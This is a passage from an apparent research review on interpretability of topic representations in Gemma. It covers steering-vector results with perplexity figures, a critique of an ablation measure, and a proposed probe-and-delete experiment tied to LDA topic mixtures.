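| Collection that supplied the topics | Steered text chosen | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, λ = 30 | Perplexity, λ = 50 |
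|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of US bills | 99% | 6.2 | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| News items | 97% | 6.2 | 7.5 | 11.0 |
| Wikipedia articles | 95% | 6.2 | 7.7 | 13.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 89% | 6.2 | 8.0 | 14.5 |
| Reddit comments | 84% | 6.3 | 7.8 | 20.1 |

Steering clearly changes the subject, but it also raises perplexity. Zheng and colleagues describe the perplexities as close to the baseline, which is fair for steering strengths up to λ = 20, where none exceeds 7.2. However, strengths of 30 to 50 produced 80% of the wins, and at λ = 50 perplexity roughly doubles or triples.

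They also measured how steering affected the probability of existing documents. Strong steering made documents on the chosen topic more probable relative to documents on other topics. This is better evidence than the generated texts, because if steering damaged the model and made all documents less probable to a similar degree, the relative probabilities would be largely unaffected. Vectors built from all of a topic's features worked better than those built from the top one, five or ten. This fits Girrbach and Akata's view that single features are poor controls and make more sense as components of a theme.

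These experiments show that later layers respond to the topic directions. They are weaker evidence that Gemma uses those directions when processing ordinary text, because a large added vector may push hidden states well outside their normal range.

### Removing topic information

Removing a direction tests more directly whether the model relies on it. At λ = 0, Zheng and colleagues' procedure deletes the part of the hidden state along the topic vector and adds nothing back. Documents on the topic then became less probable, on average, than documents on other topics. Gemma therefore predicts text about a subject worse without the matching direction, which supports the claim that it uses that direction.

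However, the measure subtracts the log-probability of off-topic documents from that of on-topic documents after the direction is removed, without subtracting the same difference for the intact model. This could bias the results, since documents on one topic may be longer or harder to predict to begin with. Averaging over topics should remove much of this bias, because a document that is on-topic for one vector can be off-topic for another, but reporting the change from the intact model would be cleaner.

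A full test for LDA's mixtures would combine this procedure with probing. Zhang and colleagues decoded the mixtures without removing them, while Zheng and colleagues removed directions that they had built from features, one topic at a time. The combined experiment would go as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for θ and find the directions in the hidden state that it reads.
2. Delete those directions at every layer and token, since a transformer could otherwise rebuild the topic from earlier words.
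3. Train a new probe to check that the information is gone.
4. Measure the increase in next-word loss, and compare it with the increase after deleting the same number of random directions that carry equal variance.

The loss should rise mainly on topical words, so an average over all words would be a poor measure. Even giving small LSTMs all the text before the current sentence improved their average predictions only slightly.

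With synthetic LDA documents, the experimenter can also predict the size of the effect. If a network gets all its information about the document from θ, deleting θ should make its predictions fall back to the collection's average word frequencies. Replacing one document's decoded mixture with another's should move the predictions to Σₖ θₖ βₖ(w) for the new mixture. Chlon and colleagues saw an effect of this kind when they transplanted symbol counts in Qwen2.5. A comparable result for θ would be much stronger evidence of a topic mixture than steering, because LDA specifies how far each word's probability should move.
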